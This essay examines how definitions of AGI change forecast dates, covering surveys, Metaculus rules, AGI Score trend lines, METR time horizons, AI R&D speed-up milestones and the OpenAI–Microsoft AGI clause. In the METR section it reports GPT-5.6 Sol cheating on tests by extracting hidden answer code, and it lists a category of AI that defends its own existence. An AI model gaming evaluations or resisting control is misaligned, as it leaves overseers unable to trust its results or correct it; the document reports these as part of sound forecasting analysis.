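Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend on how AGI is defined, as do judgments about whether a current system qualifies. Small changes in the wording of a forecasting question can move the predicted date by decades, even when the people who wrote the question didn't expect the changes to matter.

### Tasks and occupations

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. One question was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another was when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which the survey called full automation of labour. For both questions, respondents were told to think about feasibility, not adoption.

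Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached a 50% chance in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations.

The forecast date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks, which is odd because occupations are made up of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see what would be left of any occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years, so the result isn't peculiar to one sample.

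Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, people estimated when machines could do the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job likely to be among the last that machines could take over. Picturing a surgeon at work may make automation seem harder than thinking about "tasks" in general. Respondents may also have considered physical work only when answering about occupations, or assumed that full automation meant employers had actually replaced their workers.

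*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the 2116 date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The survey question excluded deployment, so some respondents probably misread it too.

The format of a question can change the forecast even when the definition stays the same. Half the respondents gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success, and the other half gave the probability of success within fixed periods such as 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format (2040) and 34 years away in the second (2057). The published date of 2047 combines answers from both formats.

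How a question is asked can affect estimates of risk as well as dates. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 in another survey was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in "1 in X" form and saw examples of other unlikely events, the median was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower.

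The survey is now better evidence about how wording affects forecasts than about AI. Its respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, less than three years later.

### Newer surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026 that used a much more detailed definition. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions.

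These dates are easy to misread, because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. To find the year by which AGI is as likely as not, one has to go to the point where the conditional probability is 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. The experts put 50% at 2050 and 75% at 2065, so 62.5% falls at around 2057. (This is rough, since it combines medians from separate questions.)

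The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median forecast of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. The project is a small forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. The median comes from people who took an online forecasting survey. They probably follow AI more closely than most and may expect faster progress, so we can't attribute all of the 20-year difference from the expert panel to the definition.

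### What would settle the question on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where people forecast future events, and each question comes with rules for deciding the answer. It has two well-known questions about AGI, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and a harder one from Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Both require a single system to pass four tests:

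| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test good enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges who try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a large multiple-choice exam |
| Technical skill | The 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, a US school exam, from images of the pages | 90% of interview-level programming problems solved at the first attempt |
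| Action | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Assembling a complicated model car from written instructions |

In October 2025, the median forecast was August 2027 for weakly general AI and October 2033 for general AI. About 1,700 people had answered the first question and 1,800 the second, on the same site, so the questions' different rules probably explain most of the six-year gap. In mid-March 2026, the median for general AI was September 2032, according to a copy of the question saved by Longterm Wiki. All these medians predate GPT-6 Astra and may have changed a good deal since.

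The median forecast for weakly general AI was December 2026 in late 2024, and the median for general AI was April 2030 in early 2025. By October 2025, the first had moved eight months later and the second three and a half years later, even though GPT-5 had come out in the meantime.

The rules may be part of the reason. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* quotes the description of the weaker question's tasks as "easily completable by a typical college-educated human", which is close to the standard that Hendrycks and colleagues use. But the SAT test requires that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. A model trained on much of the internet almost certainly has more than ten in its training data, so it could get every answer right and still not count. The median therefore depends both on what AI will be able to do and on whether anyone will build a system that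 fits the rules and run the tests.

Neither set of rules tests whether a system can remember something for two days, an ability on which GPT-5 scored zero, so a system could in principle satisfy the harder question with an AGI Score of no more than 90%. A system could also score 100% and fail that question because it can't assemble a model car. Traders on Manifold's play-money market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the winning system wouldn't really be AGI in the view of the market's creator. Only seven people had traded, so this is very weak evidence, but the worry is reasonable.

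Putting several forecasts on one chart hides differences like these. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* plots Metaculus forecasts beside those of a dozen named forecasters as predictions of when AI will do most cognitive labour, but neither of the two Metaculus questions is about that.

### Two straight lines to 100%

Nobody has to ask forecasters anything to get a date from the AGI Score. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months apart, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave them 27% and 57%. The score therefore rose by

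(57 − 27) / 29 ≈ 1.03 points a month

At that rate the remaining 43 points take a little under 42 months, and the line reaches 100% around January 2029.

Fourati, whose measure penalises uneven scores, got 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5 from almost the same data, a rise of 0.59 points a month. At that rate, the remaining 76 points would take about 130 months, and the score would reach 100% around the middle of 2036. Both measures reach 100% only when a system has full marks in all ten domains, so the two lines give dates seven years apart for the same event, and at least one must be wrong.

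Neither is a sound forecast. A straight line always fits two points perfectly, so the fit gives no clue to whether progress is really steady or how large the error might be. The date also moves a lot under small changes:

| Calculation | Date of reaching 100% |
|---|---|
| AGI Score, straight line | January 2029 |
| The same, if a stricter grader had given GPT-5 four points less | December 2029 |
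| The same, with knowledge, literacy and mathematics counting double | Early 2028 |
| The same, with those three merged into one domain | Early 2030 |
| AGI Score, growing by a constant percentage each month | Mid-2027 |
| Fourati's measure, straight line | Mid-2036 |
| The same, with zeros replaced by 1% and not by a millionth | Early 2032 |

An S-shaped curve through the same two AGI Scores would never reach 100% at all.

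The score in each domain is also capped. Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came from mathematics and from reading and writing, where it now has full marks. Those domains can't add any more points, so the total score can keep rising at the old rate only if the other domains improve faster.

Drawing a separate line for each domain gives a lower forecast. Reasoning, hearing, general knowledge and vision would all reach full marks by early 2029, and working memory would follow in late 2032. But GPT-5 scored the same as GPT-4 in storing long-term memories (0), retrieving them (4) and speed (3), so the projected scores in those domains would never rise. The total would be about 74% in January 2029, when the single line for the total score reaches 100%, and it would never exceed 77%.

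That isn't a good forecast either, because memory storage is unlikely to improve gradually. Giving a model somewhere to keep new memories could raise its score by many points at once, and we can't predict from the trend in earlier scores when a developer will do that.

Fourati simulates part of such a jump by raising GPT-5's score for memory storage from 0 to 30 out of 100 and leaving its other scores unchanged. If a model with those scores had come out in August 2026, its AGI Score would be 60%, and a line from GPT-4 through the new model would reach 100% in late 2030, almost two years later than before. On Fourati's measure, the model would score 54%, and the line would reach 100% at the end of 2029, more than six years earlier than before. The same improvement would delay one forecast and bring the other much closer, so Fourati's measure would now give the earlier date instead of the later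 one.

With no published AGI Score for any model after GPT-5, there isn't even a third point to check the lines against.

### Milestones based on task length

METR measures AI progress on a scale with no upper limit. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that the model is predicted to complete with a given reliability. Human testers first do the tasks, most of which are software tasks, and METR then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. Because task length is measured in human working time, the model may finish a 10-hour task in minutes.

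METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using a new set with much longer tasks than the old one. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In September, the Chinese site Huxiu gave a much lower figure for Astra, 12 hours. Huxiu may have confused Astra with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, for which METR's figure is 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

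If the trend continues, the time needed to reach any longer horizon is

months = 3.6 × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

A working year is about 50 times as long as a working week, so extending the horizon from a week to a year would take around 20 months. Defining AGI by a horizon ten times longer still adds only another 12 months. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% also adds about a year, if the 80% horizon is about a tenth as long, as Huxiu's figures of 70 minutes and 12 hours imply. On an exponential trend, people can therefore disagree widely about the threshold and still get similar dates.

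Forecasters have tended to underestimate progress on this measure. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of the year, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The measure has weaknesses, and some get worse as tasks get longer. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) found that the horizon depended heavily on how it treated those attempts. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes on tasks of more than eight hours in the older set.

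Models are also weaker where no computer can check the answer. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon in software therefore doesn't mean a model could replace a person for a week in any job.

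### Replacing researchers and beating experts

The AI Futures Project forecasts milestones defined by what a company would choose to do. Its Automated Coder milestone is reached when the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that they originally tied this milestone to METR's time horizon but came to see that as a serious weakness, because it is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

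Their preferred alternative is uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates were that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, so

5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028. The full version of their model has an uplift of 32 in the median case, which would add less than four months. After also weighing other evidence, the three forecasters gave medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. They all used the same definition, so the gap of more than two years between the earliest and latest medians must have other causes.

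In November the group forecast two harder milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than on the world's best human research team working without AI. All of the group now think this will likely happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. They give a 35–65% chance that it will arrive before 2028.

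Their main reason was a METR study of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR estimated that scores on an internal index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. METR also guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current extra speed, which would mean progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's contribution (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). In August, the chance of so large a speed-up by November had been less than 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

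| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | July to September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential trend in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

These methods agree better than the two lines through the AGI Score, but they are less independent than they look. Several start from METR's estimate or from data about Anthropic, and most of the tests in METR's index have clear goals and checkable answers. Choosing a good research direction is a different skill, which models lacked when METR asked them to design tests. The 1.9 could be anything from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the questions were. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn of possible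 modelling errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusions.

The wording of the researcher milestone has also changed. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* required a single system to match the best human AI researcher while working faster, at a cost low enough for a company to run it in large numbers. Under the newer description, a company compares two whole teams. A system with a serious weakness could meet this milestone if it was strong enough elsewhere, whereas a 100% AGI Score doesn't allow strengths to offset weaknesses in this way. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is closer to a cognitive definition because it requires success in almost every area, but it uses top experts as the comparison instead of well-educated adults.

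That makes it more demanding in most respects than the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which requires only the 90th percentile of professionals. Yet the AI Futures Project thinks the harder milestone could well arrive before 2028, while the median expert on the panel expected the easier one in 2050. The difference in definitions can't explain this gap. The two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve, and the AI Futures Project also had six more months of evidence.

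Past accuracy slightly favours the shorter dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had predicted the year's results about as well as people who expected it later. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades on when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about what the scores will lead to.

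### Faster research from incomplete systems

An AI system can speed up AI research long before it matches people in every cognitive domain. Research on language models takes a lot of programming, reading and running experiments, but no sense of rhythm, and written notes can replace some of the long-term memory that a model lacks. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected AI to take on research work gradually, first making everyone faster under human supervision, then handling parts of a project alone while people set the direction, and finally carrying out whole cycles of research.

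A simple formula shows how far the early stages could go. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If AI does half the work ten times as fast, research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if that half took no time at all, the speed-up could not exceed 2, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast, research goes 5.3 times as fast. As AI takes over more of the work, the abilities it still lacks therefore increasingly limit how fast research goes.

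This formula covers only labour. Progress also depends on computing power for experiments, which faster programming does little to increase. Lifland and colleagues therefore stress that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tried to establish directly whether using the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Neither answer depends on whether the model is AGI. A model with no useful hearing would have an AGI Score of at most 90%, but it could still have a large effect on how soon its successors arrive.

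This is one more reason to distrust straight-line forecasts of cognitive milestones. At 1.7 times the old pace, the 42 months left on the AGI Score's trend line would shrink to about 24. But that assumes the acceleration applies to every domain, and memory storage has made no progress to accelerate. Faster research would help with memory only if some of it went into finding a new design.

### When the target is close

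Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, points out that definitions matter more as the target gets nearer. A three-year difference between the dates forecast under two definitions mattered little in 2023, when the median forecast for machines that could do every task was 24 years away. For someone who now expects AGI within three years, that difference is as long as the whole wait.

If AI speeds up its own development as much as the AI Futures Project expects, systems might surpass an educated adult, a skilled professional and a top expert within a year or so. The choice among those standards would then move the forecast date for AGI by only a few months. The definition would still matter if it required something that the faster research didn't supply, such as a robot that can build a model car.

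The *State of AI Report 2026*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October, ends its list of predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), points out that the report doesn't define AGI. Benaich's team grades its predictions every year, and it marked two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Its rules require a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, but "AGI 2027" has no conditions.

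## Who uses cognitive definitions and who prefers others

A prediction of "AGI 2027" can leave AGI vaguely defined because little depends on it, but people need a precise definition when they use it to decide what to fix in a model, when to stop paying a business partner or which companies to regulate. Some groups have stated their preferences in papers, contracts and laws. For others, one can only infer a preference from what they choose to measure.

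### Researchers looking for weaknesses

Cognitive definitions are most useful for diagnosis. If a model can't manage a six-month building project, the failure alone doesn't show whether it forgot the plan or never made a good one, but separate tests of memory and planning can. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their framework as a diagnostic tool, and they match its domains to problems that researchers are already working on:

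- The puzzles in the ARC-AGI competition correspond to on-the-spot reasoning.
- Meta's attempts to build "world models", which include an intuitive grasp of physics, correspond to spotting impossible events in a video.
- World Labs, Fei-Fei Li's startup, works on spatial navigation, which belongs to working memory.
- Hallucinations and continual learning correspond to the two long-term memory domains.

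"A Definition of AGI" lists abilities that AI systems still lack, and on this basis it judged in 2025 that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. Developers can use such a list to choose what to work on next. They can't get that guidance from the definition in OpenAI's charter, which is outperforming people at most economically valuable work.

However, there is little evidence that developers diagnose their models this way. Even GPT-6 Astra apparently has no published rating on either cognitive list. The clearest users so far are other researchers, such as Fourati, who reanalysed the published scores.

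Psychologists have long measured abilities separately, and Kevin McGrew, who helped build CHC theory, co-wrote the definition with 32 others. But not all psychologists would call the total of those abilities AGI. Gignac and Szodorai would reserve the term AGI for correlations between abilities, and Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists.

### The two organisations behind the frameworks

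Google DeepMind wants to know how close AGI is. When Burnell and colleagues announced their framework, they said this was hard to judge because researchers lack empirical tools for evaluating general intelligence. They called cognitive science only "one important piece of the puzzle" and expected tracking progress to require many methods.

DeepMind also uses other definitions for other purposes. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues plan for systems at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, a level they take from the grid by Morris and colleagues. This level suits a safety plan, which has to cover much stronger systems than today's, but someone diagnosing an existing model needs a scale that also shows ordinary weaknesses.

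The other framework came from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation that Dan Hendrycks directs. In 2023 it published a one-sentence statement, signed by many prominent researchers and executives, that made the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. One might expect such an organisation to define AGI by how dangerous it is. Instead, Hendrycks and colleagues keep danger out of the definition and name the systems that worry them separately:

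| Type | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Engineer and produce a new pathogen that could cause a pandemic |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out complex attacks on infrastructure such as power grids |
| Self-Sustaining AI | Operate indefinitely without help, acquire resources and defend its own existence |
| AGI | Match the breadth and depth of a well-educated adult's thinking |
| Recursive AI | Carry out all of AI research and development alone, producing markedly better AI |
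| Superintelligence | Greatly exceed people in virtually all domains |
| Replacement AI | Do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones |

Their reason is that these systems could arrive before or after AGI. A model with no lasting memory and no sense of rhythm can't be AGI on their scale, but neither weakness would necessarily stop it from attacking a power grid. Conversely, a machine as capable as one well-educated adult probably couldn't engineer a pathogen, because very few well-educated adults can. Anyone who treated the arrival of AGI as the signal to start worrying could be years too late for an attack on the grid and years too early for an engineered pathogen.

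Recursive AI has its own name because it would do AI research without people. Each generation of systems could then build the next, which Hendrycks and colleagues think could lead to superintelligence. Replacement AI also needs robots or something like them, so it could come long after a machine can think as well as an adult.

The separation between AGI and Recursive AI is probably less clear in practice. A single educated adult can't run an AI laboratory, but a company could make many thousands of copies of a machine with an adult's abilities and have them study machine learning. The step from AGI to Recursive AI might then be short.

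### Governments that have to use someone else's definition

A public body that tracks AI over many years can avoid most of the argument about AGI by reporting abilities separately, as the OECD does with its nine scales. It only has to say which combination of levels would count as general intelligence if a law or policy depends on the answer.

A government that needs a definition of AGI will probably have to borrow one written by a company or a group of foreign researchers. Aguilera Briones designed his comparison procedure for people in this position, whom he calls definition-takers. He compares a company's definition of AGI to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. Such a standard may be technically sound, but a government has good reason to distrust it.

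Aguilera Briones doesn't expect better evidence about AI to solve the problem. He thinks "intelligence" is similar in several respects to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called "essentially contested concepts". These are terms from politics, art and morality that competent people never stop arguing about because the terms both describe and praise. Calling something a work of art, for example, is partly a compliment. Aguilera Briones therefore proposes that governments be able to challenge a definition, certify systems against it and revise it, which he calls "definitional sovereignty". Legislators have mostly written thresholds that don't mention AGI, as in New York and California.

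### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Investors and business partners need a rule that a court could apply. The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft was the longest test of using AGI as that kind of rule. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the agreement's changing terms from 2019 to 2026.

Microsoft and OpenAI began their partnership in July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". In its announcement, OpenAI described AGI in cognitive terms, as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. The contract instead defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*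 (2026). The 36-page document became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit.

According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when a system met this definition, and Microsoft's licences would not cover that system. The board could therefore deny Microsoft, the company's largest backer, access to a system by declaring it AGI, even though there was no agreed way to measure "most economically valuable work".

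In December 2024 The Information reported, from documents OpenAI had given to investors, that a 2023 agreement had added a profit threshold for AGI. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Critics ridiculed this as a definition of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that an iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent, and Gary Marcus wrote that by this standard the iPhone reached AGI long ago.

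The iPhone argument works only if profit was the whole test. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit requirement as an addition to the older requirement of outperforming people at most work, which no phone meets. Profit is still a poor measure of ability, since it also depends on costs, prices and competitors. The same system might pass at a company that dominates its market and fail at one with strong rivals.

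The $100 billion threshold makes more sense as a way of protecting investors. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by early 2023, and in planning documents from that time it targeted a return of $92 billion, about seven times as much, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The threshold meant that OpenAI couldn't declare AGI and end Microsoft's access before its technology could earn enough to pay the early investors what they were due.

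The next version, which OpenAI (2025) published on 28 October, took the final decision away from OpenAI. An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and several things depended on its verdict:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
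- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI.
- Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI.

OpenAI stood to gain from a verdict that AGI had been reached and Microsoft stood to lose, so it was reasonable to appoint an outside panel. But The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies didn't say who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. Without that information, outsiders couldn't have checked the verdict.

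On 27 February, OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement with Microsoft that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced terms that did not mention AGI. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost its exclusivity. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison inferred from that phrase that the AGI clause had ended. Field (2026) reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* that the companies had dropped both the clause and the panel.

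This is the best evidence of what contract parties prefer, because OpenAI and Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake and tried using AGI as a contract term in several ways before replacing it with two dates and a cap. Under the 2025 terms, if OpenAI had formally declared AGI and the panel had agreed, the revenue share would have ended. After the replacement, no payment to Microsoft depended on whether Greg Brockman was right when he welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" in September 2026.

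A cognitive definition would hardly have worked better in the contract. Hendrycks and colleagues require a score of 100% for AGI, and part of that score depends on whether a tester thinks the system's voice sounds natural. Lawyers for a company about to lose its share of OpenAI's revenue could easily have disputed that judgment.

OpenAI's leaders have also moved away from the term AGI when setting goals. Sam Altman called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025, according to The Decoder. Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, aim instead for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and they plan to define what that means when the time comes. This target is closer to what OpenAI wants to build, but it is no easier for outsiders to check than AGI if OpenAI defines it only on arrival.

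### Economists, employers and Marcus's charge

Economists mostly want to know what AI does to jobs, wages and growth. Hendrycks and colleagues leave those questions to other work, although one of them, Erik Brynjolfsson, is an economist. In studies with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, Brynjolfsson uses payroll records to compare young workers in occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. That research doesn't need a definition of AGI. An employer deciding whether to buy a system doesn't need one either, only to know whether the system can do a particular job at an acceptable cost and error rate. This claim about employers is an inference from what the decision requires, not a report of anything they have said about AGI.

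Some executives define AGI by its effect on the economy. METR lists world economic growth of 10% a year among the proposed definitions and traces it to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. At that rate, the world economy would double in about seven years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. Growth that fast would be obvious, but it would appear only after companies were using the systems across much of the economy, so a government that waited for it would have no time to prepare.

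Proof that a machine can do most work wouldn't show what will happen to workers. METR says AGI may or may not lower wages or cause mass unemployment, depending on how quickly companies adopt it, how fast it improves and what regulators allow. METR considers it crucial whether employers will still want human labour when AI workers are plentiful.

In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus objects to all economic definitions as a retreat from the flexibility and resourcefulness that people in the field had meant by general intelligence. He argues that if developers automated every job one at a time, each with its own specialised program, the result would be impressive, but none of the programs would be general. His own definition, from May 2023, requires a flexible, general intelligence that is at least about as resourceful and reliable as a person's. Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg both approved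 of it at the time.

The example shows a small but important difference in OpenAI's wording. The charter refers to "systems" that outperform people at most valuable work, so a large collection of specialised programs might qualify as AGI. The 2019 contract refers to "a" system, so each program would have to qualify by itself, and none would.

Marcus is less convincing about the history. OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, almost five years before its February 2023 statement that AGI means systems "generally smarter than humans". Marcus presents the charter's definition as a step down from that later statement. Gubrud's 1997 definition, the earliest known, already included industrial and military work. The charter's economic definition also isn't clearly easier to meet. Morris and colleagues placed it near the 99th percentile of skilled adults, far above an ordinary educated person.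 It requires less generality than Marcus wants, but more skill in many fields.

The reply to Marcus is that economic definitions are based on consequences. If thousands of specialised programs took over every office job, the people who had done those jobs would be out of work whether or not any program was general. It would therefore be bad advice to tell a finance minister not to worry because AGI was still far off.

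Each side's definition suits the question that side is asking. But people misunderstand when a company announces AGI based on evidence about paid work and they think it means a machine that can learn and do whatever a person can.

### Safety teams and lawmakers

METR, which evaluates models for dangerous abilities, states a preference for a different definition of AGI from the usual cognitive one. In its own discussion, it uses the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that take months. This definition suits an organisation concerned with what a system could do if someone misused it or lost control of it.

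The dangers METR describes include biological weapons, cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of control. It adds that systems short of AGI could pose weaker versions of these dangers. As one example, it cites a test OpenAI reported for o1, in which raters preferred the AI's plans for making chemical and biological weapons to those of experts 72% of the time. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, almost a year before GPT-5, which scored only 57% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues.

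The example also shows why safety teams need lower thresholds than "Pandemic AI", Hendrycks and colleagues' name for a system that can both engineer and produce a pathogen. A system that only gives good advice to someone with a laboratory wouldn't meet that description, but it could still make an attack much easier.

AI companies' safety policies therefore tend to set a separate threshold for each danger. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers how much AI speeds up AI progress, and it applies whether the company has observed the speed-up or only expects it. In November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Counting expectations lets a company act before the danger arrives, but it also makes the threshold depend heavily on the company's own judgement,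 in this case about its own research.

Lawmakers need thresholds that a company can't easily dispute. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies its main duties to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same revenue figure for its strictest duties and counts a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by the harm from a single incident, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

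An accountant can check a company's revenue, and an engineer can estimate computing operations from its records, without deciding whether a model understands other people's beliefs. But both numbers are indirect measures of danger. A small company could train a harmful model, and more efficient training can produce the same abilities with less computation. If better methods cut the computation needed by two-thirds in a year, a new model could match one that had just crossed California's computing threshold the year before while using only a third of the limit, and the law wouldn't count the new model as frontier.

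A cognitive profile could still help a safety team. For example, much better long-term memory might let an agent pursue a hidden aim over weeks, so a jump in its memory score would be a reason to test for that behavior. But neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor Burnell and colleagues propose using their scores to trigger safety measures.

### Whether AGI should be the goal

Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Christopher Graziul and colleagues think researchers shouldn't organise their field around AGI under any definition. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), they describe six traps of pursuing that goal. The first is the illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word assume they share a goal. The vague goal also encourages bad science, because researchers can't test imprecise claims, and it lets them present choices about values as purely technical ones.

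Their other three objections concern what the field works on and who decides. Money and circumstance can make one goal dominant without anyone showing that it is the best. Researchers who expect a general system to solve everything can put off deciding what the system is for and how to judge it. And a single goal set by a few well-funded organisations excludes other communities and disciplines. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that the field pursue more specific and more varied goals, and involve more people in choosing them.

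A cognitive definition with ten listed domains and published pass marks lets people see what they disagree about and test claims of progress. It doesn't settle whether anyone should build a machine with abilities in all ten. A hospital that wants help reading scans has no obvious need for a machine that can also keep a musical rhythm. The strongest reply is that people can use the list to find weaknesses without adopting 100% as a target. But developers will be tempted to pursue a score of 100% if it is labelled "AGI".

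Many researchers seem to share some of these doubts. The *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (2025), from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, surveyed 475 people, and 77% prioritized AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. Someone could want AGI and also want it to be safe, so the result doesn't show that 77% reject AGI as a goal.

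It also doesn't show what the respondents meant by AGI. The large forecasting surveys don't show this either, because they gave people a definition instead of asking for one. Opinion polls mostly ask the public about AI in general. A more revealing survey would ask which of several imaginary systems are AGI: a brilliant scientist that forgets everything overnight, an assistant that is average at everything, and a thousand specialised programs that together can do every office job.
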